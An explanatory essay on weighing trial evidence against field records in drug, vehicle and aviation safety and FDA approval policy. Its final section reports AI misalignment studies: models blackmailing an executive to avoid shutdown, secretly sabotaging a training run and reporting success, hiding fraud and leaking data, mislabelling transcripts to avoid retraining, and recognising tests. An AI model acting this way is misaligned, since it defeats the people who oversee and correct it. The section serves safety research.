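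The RCT-DUPLICATE team now proposes to measure a database's error before relying on it. The researchers first use the database to imitate a finished trial and compare the results. They then apply the same data and methods to a related question that no trial has answered, and adjust the result by the error they found. This works if the error is the same for both questions, which they acknowledge nobody can test. That is easier to believe if the questions are about a blood thinner after hip surgery and after knee surgery than if one is about its use after surgery and the other about its use in patients who already have clots. In one test of the approach, two reasonable methods of matching patients gave small errors in opposite directions.

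### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known disagreement between trials and field records concerns hormone therapy for menopause. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many American doctors came to believe the therapy protected the heart, and prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. A 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies put the risk of coronary heart disease among users of combined oestrogen and progestin at 0.66 times that of non-users, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined hormones or a placebo, reported that the risk in the hormone group was 1.29 times that in the placebo group, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.63.

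The observational studies went wrong partly because women who chose hormones were richer and healthier, which many people took as proof that such studies can't be trusted. But the studies also had a design mistake. As *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains, they had mostly enrolled women who were already taking hormones. In the trial, the danger was highest in the first year, when the ratio was about 1.8, and lower later. A study that enrols women in their fifth year of treatment misses that first year. It also leaves out women who had a heart attack soon after starting and then died or stopped the pills.

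The error would remain even if users and non-users had started out equally healthy. Suppose 10,000 women start hormones and 60 have a heart attack in the first year, compared with 30 among 10,000 similar women who don't start. If both groups have the same rate from the second year on, a study that begins in year two will find no harm. If the 60 were the most vulnerable women in their group, the users' later rate could even be lower than the non-users', and the study would find a benefit. Hansford (2026) traces errors of this kind to departures from the design of a randomised trial, in which follow-up starts when treatment does.

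Later researchers corrected the design of the observational studies and got results much closer to the trial's. The Women's Health Initiative had also followed women who chose whether to take hormones. When analysts grouped these women by how long they had taken hormones, the results for heart disease were consistent with the trial's. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the studies that had suggested a benefit, and counted from the time each woman started hormones. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 for the first two years, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 2.20, and 0.96 for the whole period.

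The corrected records no longer showed strong protection, though on their own they wouldn't have proved harm. Some of the remaining difference between the records and the trial may reflect a real difference in the hormones' effect, because women in the trial were 63 on average, while most women who choose hormones start them around menopause.

### Negative controls

Researchers can check for confounding with a negative control, which pairs a drug with an outcome known, or at least strongly believed, to be unrelated to it. If the records show a link anyway, something other than the drug is producing it. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* recommends such controls for detecting bias that remains after adjustment.

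RCT-DUPLICATE used pneumonia in this way for TRITON, a trial of two drugs that prevent blood clots. Neither drug should affect the lungs, but patients on the newer one had 17% fewer hospital stays for pneumonia, even after matching. They were probably healthier in some way the claims didn't record. Across the project, 29 of 35 control outcomes came out as expected. Some of these were positive controls, meaning known effects that the records should show. Five of the six trials whose controls failed still agreed well with their imitations, so a failed control is a reason for caution but doesn't prove the main result is wrong.

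Observational studies had suggested that flu vaccination roughly halved winter deaths among older people. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues examined the months before flu began to circulate, when the vaccine could hardly have saved anyone. Vaccinated people were already dying at only 0.39 times the rate of the unvaccinated. People close to death are less likely to get vaccinated, and this difference could explain all of the apparent winter benefit. Prasad objects to a recent study of covid boosters on similar grounds, because deaths from all causes fell implausibly soon after the injection.

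In 2014, Martijn Schuemie and colleagues took three published drug-safety studies, each with a different design, and ran the same analyses on sets of drugs that were not believed to cause the outcome. If chance were the only source of error, about 5% of these drugs would have produced a statistically significant result, but the actual share was much higher. They then used the spread of results for these drugs to recalculate the statistical significance of published findings, and estimated that at least 54% of the findings reported as significant would no longer be significant.

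The recalculation compares a new drug's ratio with the ratios for harmless drugs. Suppose an analyst tests 50 harmless drugs and most of the ratios fall between 0.7 and 1.5. A ratio of 1.4 for a new drug is then unremarkable, even if the database is so large that chance could not explain it. A ratio of 4 would still stand out. More patients would make each estimate more precise but would not narrow the range that confounding produces.

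### Rofecoxib and common heart attacks

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 1999. It was meant to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, it caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen but more heart attacks (0.4% of patients compared with 0.1%).

VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference in heart attacks could mean that rofecoxib raised the risk or that naproxen lowered it. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. But aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third of heart attacks, and naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of them to explain the whole difference. Still, the trial recorded so few heart attacks that a smaller protective effect combined with chance was hard to rule out.

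A placebo-controlled trial called APPROVe settled the question in 2004. Merck had enrolled about 2,600 patients to find out whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred 1.50 times per 100 patient-years on the drug and 0.78 times on placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib that September, after millions of people had taken it.

Individual doctors had almost no chance of noticing the increase. A doctor with 50 similar patients on rofecoxib for a year would expect about 0.75 of these events, compared with 0.39 without the drug. Most of the patients were middle-aged or older, so a heart attack would not have seemed strange, and nothing about it would have suggested a painkiller as the cause. By these figures, rofecoxib caused about 72 extra events per 10,000 patients a year. RotaShield caused only one or two extra bowel blockages per 10,000 infants,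 but doctors' reports revealed the problem within a year.

Studies of health records did better than doctors' reports, but their results were mixed. In 2002 Wayne Ray and colleagues found a raised risk of heart disease in Tennessee's Medicaid records at high doses of rofecoxib, but no raised risk at 25 mg or less. In the APPROVe trial, 25 mg nearly doubled the risk. A study of Kaiser Permanente patients by the FDA's David Graham and colleagues found that those on rofecoxib had about 1.6 times the risk of those on a similar painkiller, celecoxib. Its first results came out a month before rofecoxib was withdrawn. The increase was worrying, but small enough for a sceptic to blame on confounding, so the trials carried more weight.

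### Crash-test ratings and deaths on the road

Differences between drivers distort comparisons of car models. In 1994, Charles Kahane of NHTSA avoided much of this problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars in which both drivers wore belts. Because both drivers were in the same crash, their usual crash rates mattered little. When the cars were of equal weight, the driver of the car with good results in the agency's frontal test was 20 to 25% less likely to die than the driver of the car with poor results.

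IIHS has compared its own ratings with deaths per registered vehicle or per crash. Drivers of cars rated good in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. For the side test, they were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side. For the newer small-overlap test, the reduction was only 12% across all frontal crashes, probably because the test represents a small share of them and most cars in the comparison already did well in the older test.

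Crash ratings predict survival, at least in the type of crash the test imitates, but they work less well for other crashes. In 2009 IIHS ran three very small cars, all rated good in barrier tests, into heavier midsize cars from the same manufacturers, and all three did poorly. Ratings also can't predict which models will have the most deaths overall, because that depends on who buys them. Powerful sports cars often have high death rates despite decent crash protection.

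### Antilock brakes and stability control

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. On a test track, they let the car keep steering and usually shorten the stop on wet roads. (Loose gravel is an exception, and stops there were about 27% longer in NHTSA's tests.) Many safety experts expected a large fall in deaths. Stability control uses much of the same hardware but responds to skids, whether or not the driver is braking. NHTSA later estimated the effects of both systems from crash records:

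| | All crashes reported to police | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antilock brakes, cars | 6% fewer | Little or no net change |
| Antilock brakes, pickups, vans and SUVs | 8% fewer | Little or no net change |
| Stability control, cars | 5% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Stability control, pickups, vans and SUVs | 7% fewer | 20% fewer |

IIHS estimated that stability control reduced fatal crashes even more, by about a third. Anyone who used ordinary crashes as a surrogate for fatal ones would have rated the two systems about equally.

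The estimates for stability control are fairly trustworthy because researchers compared the same models shortly before and after it became standard. As a kind of negative control, they also used crashes that stability control can't prevent, such as another driver hitting a parked or stopped car, to adjust for differences in how much the cars were on the road.

Antilock brakes prevented some deaths, mainly among pedestrians and in collisions on wet roads, but fatal run-off-road crashes increased enough to cancel the gain. Nobody has fully explained the increase. One possibility is that a panicking driver who brakes and swerves will slide straight ahead if the wheels lock, but can steer off the road if they don't. Drivers may also take more risks. In an experiment with a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s, taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and observers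 posing as passengers found that drivers with antilock brakes drove less carefully.

Track tests accurately measured how the brakes performed in an emergency stop. They couldn't show how many fatal crashes begin with an emergency stop, or how drivers would change their behaviour. Such changes are also a likely reason why simulators and road recordings give different results for talking on the phone. Stability control depends less on what the driver does, and it counters skids, which start many fatal single-car crashes.

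### Matching the evidence to the hazard

A standard formula from trial design helps to explain why reports exposed RotaShield and a trial exposed rofecoxib. To have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio *HR* at the usual 5% level, a trial with two equal groups needs about

**events = 31.4 / (ln HR)²**

Dividing by the average event rate in the two groups gives the amount of exposure required.

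| True hazard ratio | Events needed | Patient-years if 1 in 100 people has the illness each year anyway | Patient-years if 1 in 10,000 does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 3,460 | 330,000 | 33 million |
| 1.3 | 456 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 2 | 65 | 4,400 | 440,000 |

APPROVe, with a risk ratio of 1.9 and a common outcome, needed only a few thousand patient-years and had about 6,400. If the outcome had been a hundred times rarer, the same trial would probably have seen one event or none. Insurance databases can supply millions of patient-years, but confounding limits what they can detect. Even in the hand-picked studies of RCT-DUPLICATE, database and trial results could differ by as much as a factor of 1.5. A risk ratio of 1.3 from records alone is therefore weak evidence, however many patients they cover. RotaShield's 30-fold risk was far larger than confounding normally produces.

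Trials are therefore best at detecting moderate increases in common illnesses, as long as the harm appears before the trial ends. Field evidence is best at detecting rare harms with a large relative risk, especially if they follow soon after use or look unusual. It is also often the only way to discover harms that depend on how people use a product, such as the crashes that offset the benefit of antilock brakes.

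Neither trials nor field records are good at detecting a small increase in a common illness that takes decades to develop. Suppose a drug raises the risk of dementia by 10% in a population where one person in 200 develops it each year. A trial would need about 33,000 people for 20 years, and few would keep taking their assigned pills for that long. Field records could easily cover enough people, but a 10% difference is smaller than the errors that negative controls routinely reveal in such records.

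## How regulators weigh the two when they decide

Regulators often have to decide before anyone has collected the evidence best suited to the hazard. How much evidence they ask for depends on the decision. A new drug normally needs controlled trials before it can be sold, but many drugs have been withdrawn because of a handful of doctors' reports.

### Drugs withdrawn on case reports

For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched regulators' records and reference books for prescription medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn in any country. For each medicine, they noted the best evidence available before its first withdrawal.

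| Best evidence before the first withdrawal | Products | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case reports | 330 | 71% |
| Animal studies or other reasoning about mechanisms | 56 | 12% |
| Non-randomised studies | 43 | 9% |
| Randomised trials | 27 | 6% |
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1% |

Case reports have become less dominant. They were the best evidence for withdrawing 85% of the withdrawn products launched in the 1950s, but only 35% (9 of 26) of those launched from 2000 to 2008. With so few recent products, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 54%. Still, one would expect a fall as insurance databases grew and regulators demanded more studies after approval.

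In an earlier study, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) found that even when regulators withdrew drugs over deaths, they relied on case reports for 83% of the 95 drugs. They suspect that agencies were often applying the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the cause.

Regulators often took years to act, however. The median time from the first published report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Of 81 drugs launched after 1950 and withdrawn over deaths, 31 were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, but 38 stayed on sale for more than two years. Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that some deaths were avoidable. That is very likely true, but both studies include only withdrawn drugs. Many other drugs must have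 had an equally alarming first report and turned out to be safe enough, and nobody has counted them. The studies therefore can't show how often a regulator who acted on the first report would have been right. Withdrawals are also rare, affecting fewer than 2% of the new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011, and three of the 222 in Downing's study.

### When weak evidence is enough

Weak evidence can justify a withdrawal because a regulator doesn't have to be sure that a drug is dangerous, only sure enough given what is at stake. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is with and without the hazard, helps with the first part of that judgement:

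**odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

Suppose 300,000 people took a new painkiller in its first year, and the FDA has three reports of liver failure. If one person in 100,000 gets liver failure each year anyway, there would be three cases among users of a harmless pill. If the pill also causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, there would be 30 more. If doctors report a tenth of cases, the FDA would expect 0.3 reports for a harmless pill and 3.3 for a harmful one. The probability of getting exactly three reports is 0.33% for the harmless pill and 22% for the harmful one, so the likelihood ratio is about 66.

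If experience with similar drugs had put the chance of such a hazard at 1%, the odds were 1 to 99 and are now 66 to 99. That is a 40% chance, so the pill is still more likely to be harmless than harmful.

For the second part of the judgement, let *p* be the chance that the hazard is real, *L* the loss if it is real and use continues, and *C* the cost of restricting the product. A restriction costs *C* whether or not the hazard is real, while doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*. The regulator should therefore restrict when

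**p × L > C**

Suppose a proper study would take a year and half of all cases are fatal. Another year on the market would kill 15 people if the hazard is real, so *p* × *L* is 0.4 × 15, or six deaths. If patients can switch to an older painkiller that would cause two extra deaths from stomach bleeding, the FDA should suspend the new pill even though it is probably harmless. If switching would cause ten extra deaths, the FDA should leave the new pill on sale while the study runs, even though the three reports are equally strong evidence in both cases.

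The same rule explains most of the difference between approval and withdrawal. Only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through them all, so an untested drug is unlikely to be of much benefit. Keeping it off the market therefore does little harm on average, and a small chance of serious harm from the drug is reason enough to wait. The two decisions also depend on different kinds of facts. Trials before approval usually have to detect a moderate improvement in a common illness, which individual doctors can't see. The most common reason for withdrawal was liver damage (18% of withdrawn products), and severe cases can be so unusual that a few of them produce a large likelihood ratio. Reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs had a ratio much closer to 1.

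*C* can also vary with the time of year. It was low when the CDC postponed RotaShield vaccinations outside rotavirus season, so the agency could act on weak evidence.

Regulators have many options short of a ban, such as adding a warning or requiring blood tests. These have smaller drawbacks than a ban but prevent only part of *L*. Britain withdrew the diabetes drug troglitazone over deaths from liver damage, while the FDA kept it on sale and told doctors to test patients' livers more often. Few patients had all the recommended tests, and the drug left the American market in 2000, more than two years after the British withdrawal. A regulator that chooses a milder measure has to estimate how many people will follow it, as the FAA had to guess how many crews would follow its directive after the first 737 MAX crash.

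### Useful drugs lost to weak evidence

Regulators who act early will sometimes withdraw a good product. Onakpoya and colleagues list the loss of effective drugs and of public confidence among the drawbacks of withdrawal. They found that 179 of the 462 products (39%) were withdrawn in only one country. Some of those may never have been sold elsewhere, but for others, regulators must have looked at similar evidence and disagreed. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

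A mistaken withdrawal can last for decades. Millions of American women took Bendectin for morning sickness before its manufacturer, facing hundreds of lawsuits that blamed the pill for birth defects, withdrew it in 1983. Studies of many thousands of pregnancies found no increase in defects. After the withdrawal, the rate of defects did not fall, and more women went into hospital with severe morning sickness. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

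A temporary suspension has fewer drawbacks than a permanent withdrawal, but only if somebody uses the time to find out whether the drug caused the suspected harm. That often doesn't happen. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a follow-up of 63 suspected reactions that medical journals had described in 1997. Researchers had not evaluated 52 of them further, and controlled studies supported the link in only three. Once a drug is off the market, its manufacturer has less reason to pay for a study, and there are no new users to observe.

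### Bradford Hill and the asthma inhaler fenoterol

When no trial is possible, regulators need a way to judge whether a link in field evidence is causal. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider. One case they apply to is fenoterol, an inhaler for asthma attacks that went on sale in New Zealand in 1976. Asthma deaths among young New Zealanders then rose steeply. In 1989 Julian Crane and colleagues compared 117 people who had died of asthma with 468 other asthma patients, and found that those prescribed fenoterol had about 1.6 times the risk of death.

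| Consideration | Question | Evidence on fenoterol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength | Is the link large? | Weak overall, but about 13-fold among patients with the most severe asthma |
| Consistency | Do different studies find it? | Yes, in later studies in New Zealand and one in Canada |
| Specificity | Is this exposure tied to this harm in particular? | Partly; the rival drug salbutamol showed no such link in New Zealand, but did in Canada |
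| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Yes, deaths rose after fenoterol went on sale |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Yes, risk rose with the number of inhalers used |
| Plausibility | Is there a likely mechanism? | Yes, each puff was a high dose and affected the heart more than salbutamol did |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else is known? | Mostly, though some other countries sold fenoterol without a similar epidemic |
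| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | Yes, deaths fell markedly after fenoterol was restricted |
| Analogy | Has something similar caused harm? | Yes, a high-dose inhaler of another drug was linked to a rise in deaths in the 1960s |

The main objection was confounding, since doctors might have chosen fenoterol for their sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway. If confounding explained the whole link, the link should have shrunk when Crane's team compared only patients with severe asthma, but it grew. The fall in deaths is harder still to explain by confounding, and Onakpoya and colleagues cite it as evidence that fenoterol caused deaths. It isn't conclusive, because New Zealand doctors were also prescribing more preventive steroids at the time.

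Only temporality is strictly necessary among Hill's nine considerations, since a cause can't come after its effect. The other eight are better read as observations with different likelihood ratios than as a checklist with a pass mark, which Hill didn't intend. The fall in deaths after the restriction would have been surprising if fenoterol were harmless, so its ratio is fairly high. The analogy with the 1960s adds much less, because people can find a precedent for almost any suspicion. Multiplying all the ratios together would exaggerate the case, since several rows partly repeat each other. Plausibility and analogy, for example, both draw on the idea that these drugs can overstimulate the heart.

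### Twin-engine aircraft over oceans

Aviation regulators have let field data and tests substitute for each other in the same decision. From 1953, an American rule required twin-engine airliners to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. This was sensible because piston engines failed often enough to justify it. Jet engines were far more reliable, and by the early 1980s airlines had years of records to prove it.

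In 1985 the FAA began allowing up to 120 minutes for aircraft whose engines had done well in service, and TWA started flying twin-engine Boeing 767s across the Atlantic. In 1988 the agency extended the limit to 180 minutes for airlines with a year's experience at 120. The permission is known as ETOPS, for extended operations by twin-engine aircraft. It depends largely on how often engines of that type shut down in flight across the whole fleet:

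| Longest permitted diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine hours |
| Over 180 minutes (from 2007) | 0.01 | 100,000 engine hours |

An engine shutdown is a useful surrogate because it happens often enough to count and is clearly linked to the disaster regulators fear, the loss of both engines far from land. At the 180-minute threshold rate, the chance that one of two engines shuts down on an eight-hour flight is about 1 in 3,000. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. Together these give roughly one double failure in 50 million flights.

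That figure assumes the engines fail independently. In 1983 all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet lost their oil near Miami because mechanics had failed to install the same type of seal on each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed. ETOPS rules therefore also cover maintenance, and airlines generally avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during a single maintenance visit.

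Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly its new 777 across oceans from the first day, before it had any service record. Its engineers reviewed the causes of engine shutdowns on earlier aircraft and had to show that the new design dealt with them. The company also flew a test aircraft about 1,000 times, including some long diversions on one engine, and ran an engine on the ground through thousands of simulated flights. In May 1995 the FAA approved the 777 for routes up to 180 minutes' flying time on one engine from a suitable airport, a week before its first passenger flight.

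The test flights alone could not have shown that the engines met the threshold. If the 1,000 flights averaged three hours, the two engines ran for a total of 6,000 hours. By the rule of three, even a perfect record would rule out only rates above 0.5 per 1,000 hours, which is 25 times the limit. The FAA relied mainly on the design analysis as strong prior evidence. European regulators at first allowed only 120 minutes, with a longer limit to follow after a year of good service. The 777's later record has supported the FAA's decision, though one success doesn't show that the European approach was too cautious.

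The FAA also kept counting shutdowns after the approval, and could demand repairs or shorten the permitted diversion if the rate was too high. Because a shutdown is easy to notice and airlines must report it, the FAA would probably have learned that the approval was a mistake before an aircraft was lost.

### One pivotal trial instead of two

The FDA has recently moved in a similar direction, asking for less evidence before approval and promising to collect more afterwards. For decades it generally expected two convincing trials, although since 1997 the law has allowed one trial with "confirmatory evidence" from elsewhere. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would become the norm. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biologics.

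Supporters of approving drugs on a single pivotal trial argue that a second trial matters less now that scientists understand how drugs work and can check whether a drug hits its target in the body. A pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. Supporters also point out that two badly designed trials can both be wrong, and that reviewers could examine a single trial more carefully.

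They concede that the second trial guards against luck. An inert drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and about 6 in 10,000 of passing two. What matters to patients, however, is the share of passing drugs that are inert, which depends on the share of drugs entering trials that work. The table is based on a 90% chance that a drug that works will pass each trial.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Inert share of drugs that pass one trial | Inert share of drugs that pass two |
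| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| One in ten | 20% | 0.7% |

One trial is therefore adequate for a drug with good prior evidence but risky for one that is unlikely to work. Requiring a second trial would reject more working drugs, since only 81% of them would pass both. The figures for two trials are also too optimistic if the trials share a flaw.

FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft of the detailed rules published in June, follows much the same logic. A company with one trial needs either a highly persuasive result or strong supporting evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a related disease. If the drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand, the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient. For severe diseases without good treatments, the FDA may accept more uncertainty because it also considers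 the risk of rejecting or delaying a drug that works. This is close to the rule *p* × *L* > *C*, with the delay as *C*.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that FDA staff may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies previously had to justify offering only one. The draft guidance is stricter in one respect, because it favors outcomes that patients would notice over surrogate end points.

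Approvals had been moving toward a single trial for years. More than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had a single pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals most often relied on one study, and worries that this weakens the evidence on both safety and benefit. Cancer drugs have long been approved this way, so the new single-trial default should matter most for other diseases.

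Some critics object mainly to how the FDA made the change. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, called it dangerous to alter the review process through a two-page article without explaining who was consulted or what data supported the change. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly led the FDA's drug centre, cited the policy as one of his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the scientific factors in the article reasonable but noted that it gave no details of the promised monitoring after approval.

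In December 2025 the FDA said that companies applying to sell certain medical devices could use health-record studies without always submitting identifiable data on each patient, and that it would consider the same for drugs. In March 2026 it merged its separate databases of side-effect reports into one that can publish reports in real time, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency*. Analysts may therefore spot a signal sooner, but the new system still misses cases that doctors never report.

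It is unclear how firmly the FDA will hold to the one-trial policy. Makary and Prasad have both left their posts. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports that in July, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said some of Makary's other journal articles were not FDA policy, but he didn't include the one-trial article. Diamantas is now leaving too. The FDA has continued in the same general direction, though, and in October it announced a plan for more flexible reviews of rare-disease drugs (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

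Dropping a trial also removes safety data. Two trials of median size in which no patient has a particular side effect rule out rates above about 0.5%, but one such trial rules out only rates above 1.1%. Monitoring after approval can make up for much of that loss, at least for rare and striking harms, but patients bear the risk in the meantime.

Monitoring is much worse at revealing that a drug doesn't work. Prasad and Makary cite the leukaemia drug imatinib, whose benefit was large enough to show up in national death rates, but few drugs have an effect that big. If an inert drug for heart failure passes its only trial, some patients will improve and others will get worse, as they would have without it, and doctors will have no particular reason to file a report. Researchers could use health records to compare its users with other patients, but the errors in such comparisons are often as large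 as the drug's supposed benefit. The FDA would usually need another randomised trial to find out whether the drug works.

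## AI misbehaviour in production and in constructed scenarios

AI developers also test their products before release and monitor them afterwards, though they design most of the tests themselves. Their evidence of misalignment comes from real use (production evidence) and from constructed scenarios. Much of this work now concerns agents, which are AI models that can act through software, such as by editing files or sending emails.

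### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known constructed scenarios come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one that it published in June 2025, a model handling email for a fictional firm read that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic ran this on 16 models from several companies, and many threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately closed off most other ways of avoiding the shutdown, and they knew of no similar case in real use.

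Anthropic then tried to remove the behaviour through training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. Its rate of misbehaviour across three test scenarios, including the blackmail one, fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons. But training on scenarios so similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user about an ethical dilemma, reduced misbehaviour on the test just as well and also improved the audit results.

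Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its released models, on scenarios like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations unlike those, it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models. Its low blackmail rate was therefore weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, much as a car's good driver-side crash rating was weak evidence about safety on the passenger's side.

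### Sabotage, fraud, leaks and false labels

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in more recent models. They thought of situations in which an agent could do harm and ran them with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. In Petri, an AI model called the auditor plays the people and computer systems that the tested model deals with. After revising a scenario until it produced interesting failures, they ran it unchanged 20 times on each model.

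In the sabotage scenario, an agent at an AI lab objects to a training run, and its manager overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro often secretly made sure the training had no effect and then reported success. In the fraud scenario, a founder closing a company asks an agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to himself. In the leak scenario, an agent finds that its company is publishing a misleading safety result and can't get managers to correct it.

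| Scenario | Behaviour counted | Highest count | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage | Secretly interfering with the project | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | 1 of 20 for Kimi K2.6, none for ten others |
| Fraud | Altering company records to hide evidence | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | From 19 of 20 down to none |
| Leak | Sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 for six models, none for six others |

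These counts show that some models will do these things, but they aren't a sound basis for ranking the models. Lynch and colleagues adjusted each scenario while watching particular models, so a low count for another model may only mean that nobody searched for a version that would make it misbehave. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The counts also don't measure how often real agents meet such situations.

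They also leave out some of the more interesting behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked nothing itself in its 20 runs of the leak scenario. In a separate run, it gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a post to outside researchers. The automated scoring would not count this as a leak. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 altered records in 13 runs, but in other runs it refused to help or warned the investors without the founder's permission.

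Lynch and colleagues also ran something closer to a controlled experiment. AI developers often use one model to grade another, so they gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had obeyed. When the prompt said that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequences, so that the correct label would no longer lead to that training, it gave the wrong label in 17%. Only the stated consequence had changed, so it must have caused most of the errors.

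The size of the effect depends heavily on wording, though. A stricter definition of compliance cut the rate from 86% to 7%, mainly because the model then usually declined to give a label. Judges from other companies gave wrong labels in 1 to 14% of calls under the original wording, but the researchers had picked transcripts on issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Researchers also rely on AI judges to read evidence from real use, so the result matters there too.

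### Evaluation awareness

To measure how often a model recognises a test, researchers can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They can also show a transcript to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether it comes from a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used both methods on their company's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also counted reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model.

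| Share of GPT-5.2 transcripts in which | Real conversations | Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) | Tests for cheating on tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fresh copy says it is a test | 5.4% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The reasoning discusses grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat a model's unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound on awareness, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. They treat its ability to spot a test when asked as closer to an upper bound. For the scheming tests, awareness could therefore be anywhere from 27% to nearly 100%. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions contribute a good deal to the high figures in the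 top row, and a model in the middle of a task may not have considered those clues.

A model that mentions being tested less often isn't necessarily less aware of it. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. While it trained its o3 model to be more capable, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment scenarios. Later training had mixed effects. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs by the time of release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to leave thoughts about grading and oversight out of its written reasoning.

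A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect its behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Lynch and colleagues report a more direct experiment, in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. The suppression may have had other effects too, but the result suggests that the original 0% was partly due to awareness of the test.

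An unrealistic test could make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, and also sabotaged the most. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but these are too few runs to show an effect in either direction. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude models sometimes read such a scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and act as an AI in fiction would.

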